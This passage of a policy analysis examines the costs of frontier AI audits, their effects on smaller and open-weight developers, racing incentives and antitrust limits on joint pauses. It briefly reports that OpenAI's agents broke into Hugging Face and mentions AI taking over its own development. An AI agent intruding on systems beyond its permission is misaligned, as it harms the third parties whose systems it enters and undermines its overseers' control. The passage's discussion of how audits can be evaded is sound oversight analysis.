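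Neither side's figures are much use for estimating the cost of frontier audits. They were for products with particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a draft of the Act would cost developers of general-purpose models, as a percentage of the total investment in each model. This measure suits companies that spend heavily before they sell much. But the estimate predates both the final Act and the Code of Practice, which added the duty to use outside evaluators.

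American lawmakers have gone ahead with little public information about price. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the state's bill on voluntary verifiers, contains no cost figure. It quotes business groups that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked the resources for complex audits. Those groups opposed a related bill, but a shortage of auditors would raise fees.

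The analysis also describes amendments meant to avoid duplicate work. California's new commission would accept, where practicable, a report that a company had prepared for a similar requirement elsewhere. This could save as much in staff time as in fees, because engineers would not have to answer the same questions twice.

Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the Illinois Act requires each large frontier developer to pay a pro rata share of what the state expects to spend on administering the Act, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The Act does not say whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares based on size. If administration cost $2 million a year and five developers paid equally, each would owe $400,000. The Act does not set a price for its audit.

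### What audits of company accounts cost

Among comparable regimes, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed after the Enron scandal, has the best measured compliance costs. It requires managers of listed companies to assess their own financial controls, such as the rules on who may approve a payment. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also check that assessment. This check resembles an audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, since both examine whether internal rules work in practice.

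The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) covers 98 companies that lost their exemption from having an outside auditor check their financial controls between 2020 and 2022. In the year the check became compulsory, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a trial run. These figures are approximate, because the sample was too small to represent all listed companies and auditors do not bill separately for the check.

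The study also cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti on what companies spend internally. Companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. The cost rises with company size, but much more slowly than revenue does. It would fall from 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue and $1 million in costs to 0.009% for one with $20 billion in revenue and $1.8 million in costs.

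Even in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, small companies spent a larger share of their revenue on audits than large ones did. According to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, an earlier GAO report found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

First audits of AI developers may cost more than later ones. One paper GAO reviewed found that audit fees rose by more than 50% at companies that became subject to the outside check between 2004 and 2007, when it was new. Fees at companies already subject to it rose by about 8%. In 2007 the accounting oversight board dropped some procedures it considered unnecessary.

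Costs can also grow without any change in the rules. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the oversight board for demanding more, while the board's officials said its standard had not changed since 2007 and its approach to inspections had stayed consistent. This is one company's experience, but an "auditor of auditors" for AI could have a similar effect, because auditors who expect someone to inspect their work will document more of it and charge for the extra hours.

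Frontier audits will probably cost more than these figures suggest. GAO measured the price of adding one check to an audit that companies already bought from an established profession with detailed standards. An AI developer has to buy a new kind of audit from a small number of specialists.

### A $5 million audit

Suppose a yearly compliance audit costs $5 million, an invented figure. The thresholds come from the FRONTIER Act's two tiers and are averaged over the three years the bill counts.

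| | At the lower threshold | At the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | About $17 million | $1.67 billion |
| Yearly AI spending | $333 million | $3.33 billion |
| Audit as a share of revenue | 30% | 0.3% |
| Audit as a share of AI spending | 1.5% | 0.15% |

The audit would cost the smaller company thirty per cent of its revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of what it can afford. It already spends about twenty times what it earns, so it must be living on money from investors or a parent company. The audit would make it use up that money only slightly faster. The burden would be heavier for a company that had to live on its sales, but such a company could not spend $333 million a year on AI.

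Compliance would cost developers more than the audit fee. GAO calculated from a 2013 study that auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies subject to the outside check spent on complying with this part of Sarbanes-Oxley. If the same ratio held for AI, a developer paying $5 million for an audit would spend a little over $10 million a year on compliance, not counting repairs and delays. That is about 3% of AI spending at the lower threshold and 0.3% at the upper one.

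Developers in the top tier would also have to pay for a licensed verifier, in addition to the yearly audit. If the verifier charged $20 million a year, the company at the upper threshold would pay $25 million for both, or 0.75% of its AI spending. That is still half the share that the smaller company would pay for its audit alone. Congress could reduce the top tier's fees by letting one examiner do both jobs, or by letting the verifier rely on the auditor's evidence.

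### The price of delay

Suppose a new model would add $6.5 billion a year to Cedar's revenue, or about $18 million a day. A 30-day wait would cost Cedar about $530 million in sales, more than a hundred times the price of the audit.

This figure overstates the loss in some ways. Cedar would not pay for the computing those customers would have used, so it would lose less in profit than in revenue. Some of the sales may also only be postponed. If the model still sold for a full year, starting 30 days later, the loss would be the cost of waiting for the money, about $53 million at a 10% annual rate. But a customer who signs a long contract with a competitor during those 30 days could be lost for much longer.

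This kind of delay occurs when a model needs approval before release, or when a developer agrees to a period of government testing and holds the release until it ends. The examiner can avoid the delay by finishing while the developer is still preparing the model for release. A yearly audit does not cause this delay under the Illinois Act or the FRONTIER Act, because neither requires a developer to wait for the report before releasing a model.

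Suppose Cedar needs 60 days after the main training run to fine-tune the model, test its own safeguards and prepare the product. The outside test takes 30 days.

| When the outside test starts | What happens | Days of delay | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | It ends on day 50, and later changes are trivial | 0 | None |
| Day 20 | It ends on day 50, but a late change needs a 5-day retest after day 60 | 5 | $89 million |
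| Day 50 | It ends on day 80 | 20 | $356 million |
| Day 60 | It ends on day 90 | 30 | $534 million |

Testing alongside development therefore works under three conditions. An examiner must be free when Cedar is ready, which is hard to guarantee while there are so few examiners. The early version must be similar enough to the final one for the results to apply to both. And the test must not find a serious problem. If it did, Cedar would need time for repairs, although it would be better to learn of the problem on day 50 than on day 90.

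An examiner who is there from the start may waste some work on versions that Cedar later abandons. Even if this doubled the fee to $10 million, the extra $5 million would equal less than seven hours of sales from the new model. A developer in Cedar's position should gladly pay it. This gives developers a commercial reason to accept the continuous checks that Brundage and colleagues recommend for accuracy.

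An emergency order could cause a longer and less predictable delay. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use inside the company as well as its release. The order would have to state what would end it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. It could be limited to certain customers, uses or means of access. If Cedar lost a tenth of the new model's sales for 30 days instead of all of them, the cost would fall from about $530 million to $53 million, so a narrow order would be worth the effort of drafting.

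### Who bears the cost in the end

Investors will probably bear most of the fixed costs at first. Cedar presumably already charges the price that earns it the most, and a $5 million audit doesn't change how many customers would leave if it charged more. Even if Cedar passed the whole fee on to its 20 million subscribers, each would pay only 25 cents more per year.

Developers are more likely to pass on costs that rise with use than fixed costs. If a filter makes every answer 1% more expensive to produce, Cedar has a reason to raise prices, especially if its competitors have to add a filter too. Cedar will find it harder to pass the cost on if customers can switch to a developer that the law does not cover. A small developer will also struggle to recover a fixed fee from its few customers (discussed in the section on new and smaller developers).

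A company may recover some of an audit's cost by paying less to raise capital. Several studies that GAO reviewed found signs that companies with lighter disclosure duties, including exemption from the outside check, paid more for capital because investors knew less about them. If Cedar had raised $10 billion and an audit led investors to accept a yearly return 0.05 percentage points lower, Cedar would save $5 million a year, the full price of the audit. Nobody has measured such an effect for AI safety audits, and investors may care less about catastrophic risk than about false accounts, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

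Allen and Lewis-Western (2025), two accounting researchers, told Congress that financial regulation has important indirect costs that may not depend on a company's size. For an AI developer, these might include senior engineers' attention or a useful experiment that nobody runs because it would need too much paperwork. The public also loses if compliance slows down valuable research.

Taxpayers pay for public inspectors and for any regulator whose fees don't cover its budget. They also share the cost of private audits, because companies can usually deduct business expenses from taxable profit. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a $5 million audit would reduce a profitable developer's tax by about $1 million. A developer that makes a loss would save nothing that year, but could usually carry the loss forward and pay less tax once it became profitable.

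## Effects on new and smaller developers

Fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than a large one's, so large developers could gain from strict rules despite having to comply with them. But an examination can help a newcomer, because customers who have never heard of a company may trust an independent report on it. The first compulsory audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028, so nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI, and the best evidence comes from other industries.

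### How rules can protect established developers

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a company trying to weaken a competitor can sometimes do better by raising the competitor's costs than by cutting its own prices until the competitor loses money. It is easier to compete against high-cost firms than low-cost ones, so the tactic can be profitable even if the competitor stays in business. A new regulation can have this effect if the company that lobbies for it can comply cheaply.

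OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks and work with outside evaluators. A law requiring both would add less to their costs than to those of a company that does neither.

A cost that rises with use, such as the cost of running a compulsory filter, can push up a small competitor's prices and let an established developer raise its own. A fixed audit fee protects the established developer only if it causes a competitor to close or never to start. Suppose investors would back a new developer only if they expected it to make a profit of at least $35 million a year. An annual compliance bill of $10 million would stop them from backing one that they expected to make $40 million before paying it, but not one that they expected to make $400 million.

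Such borderline cases are probably rare at the frontier, because training costs already keep most companies out. The FRONTIER Act's audit would apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and compliance would add only a few per cent to that spending.

Training may become cheaper, and Ball warns that the smaller firms a fixed threshold would eventually cover may be unable to comply. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. A $10 million compliance bill would rise from 10% of the run's cost to 40%. Ball would rather base regulation on the company than on the model. The FRONTIER Act's spending test also helps smaller firms, since a company with a small budget stays exempt however cheap computing becomes. The EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on compute alone,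 so it is more exposed to this problem.

### How a certificate could help a newcomer

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported California's SB 813 partly because the bill's higher safety standard would give developers who exceed the minimum "a credible way to show it", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Suppose Birch, a little-known developer, wants to sell its model to 20 hospitals. Each hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that Birch's security is poor and expects to lose $5 million if it is, so each wants a $1 million discount. A trusted audit lowers their estimate to 5% and the discount to $250,000. Birch then earns $15 million more from the 20 contracts, and the audit costs $5 million. Cedar would gain less from the same kind of audit because the hospitals already know Cedar.

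An audit helps a new developer win over hospitals only if the hospitals trust the auditor. If any company can buy a good report, a careful newcomer has no way to stand out, so lenient auditors harm good small developers as well as the public. California's certificates would depend heavily on the verifiers' reputations, because the July version of SB 813 required the state to announce that publishing a standard was not an endorsement of any model.

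A voluntary certificate can also become a barrier once buyers expect it. The July version of the bill reserved one seat on the commission that writes the standards for a business with fewer than 100 workers, which might help keep the process affordable. It reserved another for a larger business.

### Evidence from data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable from May 25, 2018, limits how companies use personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on the suppliers that provide websites with advertising, video and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded each site's suppliers.

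One week after enforcement began, the number of links between websites and suppliers had fallen by 15%, and the market had become 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to keep large suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, the number of links and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

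The first week's figures are more reliable than the later ones. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate that trend from the law's effect. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The recovery may therefore have happened because websites stopped worrying about the law, rather than because small suppliers had adapted to it.

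Websites seem to have preferred well-known suppliers partly to reduce their own legal risk. A hospital that buys an AI model has less reason to be this cautious, because it does not break the Illinois Act if the developer skips an audit. AI buyers would favor well-known developers more strongly if insurers or government departments insisted on certified models.

The study also found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because the maximum fine depended on worldwide revenue. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act does too, so a developer with few European customers might decide that serving them isn't worth the risk.

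*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on new products. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%.

The apps that left had few users, so their loss probably did little harm. The drop in new apps matters more, because the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages unpromising projects also prevents some future successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually be 32% lower, though this excludes privacy improvements that consumers don't notice.

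The paper also lacked a good comparison group, because the GDPR affected developers all over the world. Entry fell in Apple's store too, which makes a change in Google's policies a less likely explanation. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This version of the paper had not been peer reviewed.

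The percentages don't apply to frontier AI. The GDPR covered people who write apps in their spare time as well as Google, whereas frontier audit laws cover only companies with very large budgets or sales. But the finding about unpredictable success is relevant. If compliance costs deterred one of the few companies able to challenge the leading developers, the loss could be large, and nobody would know which company it was.

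### Staying just below a threshold

Companies can also avoid a rule by staying too small for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an outside check of financial controls only for listed companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2021) found an unusual number of companies just below this threshold and two others, but only in years when the thresholds applied. Companies stayed below them mainly by borrowing money instead of issuing shares, without changing their operations.

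The 2021 draft estimated that the rules it studied cost a typical listed company a total of 4.1% of its market value, with a heavier burden on small companies. Yet these costs explained only 7.4% of the decline after 2000 in the chance that a venture-backed company would go public.

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, studied the $75 million threshold and found a smaller effect. From 2003 to 2015, he counted 151 more annual reports from companies just below the threshold than the 1,121 expected without it. Almost all the excess came before 2010. This casts doubt on claims that the rules are still very expensive, though companies may also have found it costly to stay below the threshold.

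For AI, the compute threshold would be the easiest to avoid. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop about 5% early and lose little capability, as long as it also limited later training. A developer planning 3 × 10^26 would have to give up two-thirds of its run, and its model would probably be much worse. So the developers most likely to cut a run short are those planning to go just over the threshold, and a regulator should be suspicious of a cluster of models at 9.9 × 10^25.

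Holding down revenue to avoid regulation makes less sense. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year and a developer makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Turning customers away to stay below the Illinois threshold of $500 million would increase its profit only if its sales would otherwise be less than $520 million. A company whose sales double every year grows from $500 million to $520 million in about three weeks.

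### The first maker of a new device

Approval before release could burden small developers more than audits do. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern studied how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company to offer a new type of device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer than companies that followed with similar ones. Fierce Biotech reported that she put the cost of this delay at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market.

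Smaller medical technology companies were less likely to be first to market, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference in waiting times between first and later entrants. Stern suggested that regulators could reduce uncertainty by publishing guidance promptly and communicating better.

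Administrative work can take up much of the wait for certification. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* cites an industry survey in which certification in the EU took a median of about 19 to 22 months. Preliminary review and issuing the certificate accounted for a substantial share of that time, although neither involves technical assessment. The survey was voluntary, and nobody independently audited the results.

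*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examined what happened when American regulators eased the rules for some established types of device but not for others. More companies entered the markets where rules were eased, and the number and quality of new technologies rose, especially among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation.

These studies have little bearing on the Illinois Act, which doesn't make developers wait for approval. They matter more for the MONITOR Act and for the compulsory tests that Hassabis proposes. If a small company built the first model that kept learning after release, examiners would have to work out how to test it, and later developers would benefit from what the examiners learned. If the company had no other product and spent $333 million a year, a 7.2-month wait would cost it about $200 million, forty times the price of a $5 million audit.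 Cedar could live on its existing sales during such a wait.

Clear instructions on what to submit would help small developers without weakening the test. Rogers' findings also support lighter rules once examiners understand a kind of model well. The devices Rogers studied were already familiar, so the findings don't support light rules for a model with dangers that nobody has studied.

### Who supported the laws

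Large developers' record on state bills doesn't fit well with the idea that they want audit laws mainly to keep out competitors. If that were their main aim, they would probably favour laws that burden small companies.

In 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet among the bill's opponents. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reported that other groups with Amazon, Google and Meta as members also opposed it. Without naming the bill, OpenAI signalled that it opposed California's approach to regulation.

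By July 1, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported the Illinois audit law. Neither company appears on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of SB 813's supporters and opponents as of that date. TechNet and a local business association opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. When Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the state laws a step in the right direction, CIO Dive reported. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* cited statements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

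The Illinois law applies to its two prominent supporters and exempts companies with modest revenue. SB 813 is voluntary, so it doesn't directly raise anyone's costs. Some of the richest companies, which should gain most from a barrier to entry, belonged to associations that opposed SB 53.

The trade associations weren't obviously defending small developers either. In the passages the committee quoted, TechNet complained about a patchwork of state rules, citing a bill in Ohio and a pilot scheme in Connecticut. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

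OpenAI and Anthropic could still have selfish reasons for their support. A mild law may prevent a harsher one, and a single federal rule would be cheaper to follow than several state laws. OpenAI backed the Illinois audit before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so embarrassment over the break-in can't explain its change of position since 2025.

A company's position on rules that could seriously hurt it reveals more about its motives. OpenAI's June blueprint would have let a government agency test its models but not block them. Anthropic's framework would let officials stop a release in some circumstances, and it exempts developers with low revenue and modest research spending, an exemption that a company trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to propose. Neither position proves a motive, however. OpenAI may sincerely doubt that officials can judge a model well, and Anthropic may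 expect to pass tests that other large developers would fail. Legislators can instead judge a bill by which developers it covers and what it would cost them, since a rule proposed for selfish reasons can still protect the public.

### Developers who publish their weights

Once a developer has published its model's weights, an unfavorable audit or an order to stop comes too late. Ball adds that the developer can't guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, since anyone with the weights can remove them, often with very little computing power.

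What an examiner has to test depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer offers it only through its own service, the examiner needs to know whether the filters work. If the developer publishes the model for others to download, the examiner should assume that somebody will remove the filters, and test how much help the model could then give a criminal. A model that could safely be sold through a service could fail this test if it were published.

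Examining a published model is simpler in one respect, because Alder's published weights never change and the report would remain an accurate description of them. Its conclusions could still become outdated if others trained the model further or built better tools around it.

A developer that gives its model away may struggle to pay for the examination. Alder could afford it because it has wealthy investors. A university group or a non-profit that trained a model on donated computers might have almost no cash. The Illinois Act would exempt both because their revenue is low, so the developers that most need an examination before release could be the least likely to have one.

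There are also good reasons not to discourage publication. Ball argues that open models help competition, open science and the spread of technology, and in 2025 he judged that their benefits at the frontier probably outweighed the extra risk, though he warned that this could change. A start-up that can't afford to train a large model can build its product on a published one, and researchers can examine the weights without the developer's permission. A rule that stopped publication would therefore remove one of the cheapest ways into the industry. (The next section discusses Chinese open models.)

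A staged release would preserve most of these benefits. The developer could first offer the model through its own service for a few months while an examiner tested it without its safeguards. The developer could then publish the weights if the results were acceptable, or could still switch the service off if they weren't.

### Relief for smaller developers

Exempting small companies is the simplest remedy, and it seems to work for financial reporting rules. Ewens and colleagues calculated that abolishing the Sarbanes-Oxley rules would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public only from 0.95% to 0.96%, because many of these companies were already small enough to be exempt. But an AI developer with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. Exemptions are therefore best suited to paperwork. Any developer of a dangerous model should have to protect its weights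 and undergo some outside testing, whatever its revenue.

Graduated duties would avoid a sudden jump in costs. A developer that had just crossed a threshold might spend $1 million on a short audit of its security and its most dangerous capability, then move to the full $5 million audit after two years. Since 2012, American law has given newly listed companies a similar period of lighter rules if outsiders hold less than $700 million of their shares. Companies cluster below that threshold too, so graduated duties don't stop companies from avoiding thresholds, but smaller steps give them less reason to do so.

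The EU's Code of Practice lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluation. The EU usually defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in yearly turnover or no more than €43 million in total assets. Alder, which has spent $2 billion on AI, earns so little that it could qualify if it had 200 staff. The AI Office should help such a company with forms but not weaken its evaluation.

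Subsidies would make audits cheaper for small developers while still requiring them. If five large developers each paid $2 million a year into a fund, it could buy two $5 million audits a year for developers that couldn't afford them. A regulator should assign the auditors, because a small company could otherwise choose a lenient one as easily as a large company could. The fund would not cover the time the company's own engineers spend on the audit, which could matter more to a team of thirty than the fee.

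Governments can provide computing power instead of money. Axios reports that SB 53 will make cloud computing available to smaller developers and researchers, who could use some of it to run safety tests before an audit.

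## Effects on rivalry between leading developers and between countries

A developer that spends three more months making a model safe gives its competitors more time to overtake it. Supporters of mandatory inspection argue that common rules would ease this pressure, because every leading developer would have to do the same work. Opponents reply that rules in one country help developers in another. Who is right depends largely on which developers the rules cover and how often inspectors catch violations.

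### A race between two developers

Suppose Cedar has an equally strong competitor, Elm, and both are preparing a new model. Each can do three months of extra safety work or skip it. If they launch together, each earns $10 billion. If only one skips the work, it launches first and earns $14 billion, while the other earns $6 billion. Each company that skips the work adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each company $40 billion, which lowers each company's expected profit by $2 billion.

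| | Elm does the work | Elm skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar does the work | Cedar $10 billion, Elm $10 billion | Cedar $4 billion, Elm $12 billion |
| Cedar skips it | Cedar $12 billion, Elm $4 billion | Cedar $6 billion, Elm $6 billion |

Cedar earns $2 billion more by skipping the work, whatever Elm does, and the same is true for Elm. Both therefore skip it and earn $6 billion each instead of $10 billion, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If an examiner reliably caught any developer that skipped the work, and the penalty was more than $2 billion, both would do the work and be better off. A company could therefore sincerely support a rule requiring work that it would not do on its own.

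The dilemma disappears if an accident is costly enough to the company that causes it. If an accident would cost Cedar $100 billion, the added risk from skipping the work would lower its expected profit by $5 billion, more than the $4 billion it would gain in sales. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which no disaster is large enough to deter the competitors. This could happen if Cedar thought Elm's model would cause the disaster anyway, because Cedar's own caution would not prevent it.

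### Racing to the precipice

The best-known mathematical version of this argument is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

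A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, that level is 0.5. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so this would raise its expected payoff by 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and the extra risk in those cases would lower its expected payoff by the same amount, so it has no reason to change.

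The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous here. So does knowing the other teams' capabilities, because a leader with a close competitor cuts back on safety to stay ahead. An examiner should therefore be careful about telling Elm how good Cedar's unreleased model is. The examiner could confirm that both companies had met the minimum without revealing which was ahead.

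The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers share a market and release new models every few months. The model also assumes that a disaster affects every competitor equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls on the developer that ignored safety. Reality is probably in between, since OpenAI suffered most from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face but the whole industry came under suspicion.

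### When examination fails to help

In the example with Cedar and Elm, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the $2 billion gain from skipping the work.

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does skipping still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | No |
| 20% | $3 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| 80% | $90 million | $72 million | Yes |

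Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer fined the maximum of $1 million a day for 90 days would owe $90 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed $2 billion only for a company with a turnover above about $67 billion. Fines in current laws and bills therefore look too small to change the behaviour of a developer in a close race.

An order to delay the launch until the developer finished the safety work would be more effective. Cedar gains from skipping the work only because it launches first, so the order would remove the gain even without a fine. But the examiner would have to notice the skipped work before the launch.

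The rules also work poorly if Elm is outside the regime. Suppose Cedar has to do the work and Elm skips it. Cedar earns $4 billion instead of the $6 billion it would earn if both skipped it, and Elm's profit doubles to $12 billion. The public still benefits because the chance of an accident falls from 10% to 5%, but Cedar has a strong reason to lobby against the rules.

### How rivalry has changed safety commitments

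Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, it replaced this promise with a more flexible policy, under which it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the main justification was that the total risk depends on every frontier developer, and that less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

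Anthropic gave competition as its reason for rewriting its safety promise. This is good evidence that competition can weaken such a promise, but it is also a convenient reason for a company that wants to keep selling new models. An outside examiner could not have held Anthropic to the old promise after the change.

Calls for a joint slowdown followed in the summer. In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reports that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On September 4, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development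 together.

Amodei's September essay then proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported him, although Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. A company that did so could appear to slow down while its most dangerous models kept improving in private, and an examiner would need access to training runs to detect this.

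Rivalry can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is a public example of this pressure from competitors, though OpenAI's November contracts show how a company can copy a promise and deliver less. Amodei still wants legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

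### When competitors may cooperate

Developers that agreed with each other to slow down, without a law requiring it, could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning whatever the justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output.

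| What competitors do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of an attack or a security flaw | Low, if they leave out prices, costs, customers and business plans |
| Test models together | Usually manageable, if the cooperation is no wider than it needs to be |
| Decide separately to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each hire the same auditor, whose findings can trigger a pause at all of them | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
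| Agree with each other to pause | High |
| Obey a law that requires a pause | Very low |

A joint pause by AI developers might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the industry. Even so, companies that joined a pause would risk years of litigation and triple damages. The promises, checks and penalties for cheating that make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

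Agreeing on common safety standards falls between sharing information and agreeing on the pace of development. A standard that requires every developer to test whether its models could help with biological weapons lets each meet it as fast as it can, but one that forbids releasing more than one model a year directly limits output. Standards can also exclude competitors, so smaller developers should be able to take part in setting them, and no standard should include a requirement that only one company's technology can meet.

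Officials have offered limited reassurance about antitrust. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. In September Stanley Woodward, head of the department's antitrust division, invited AI developers to bring their concerns to it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

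Guidance from these agencies would not stop private lawsuits. In September, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, as reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements supporting a slowdown don't by themselves prove an agreement, but the case shows why lawyers are cautious. A law on joint research ventures gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

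On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would go further. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation: sharing information about serious AI security risks, and agreeing to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before starting a joint delay, but they would not need its approval. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was essentially their only purpose. The Attorney General could still seek an order against an agreement likely to increase the overall risk.

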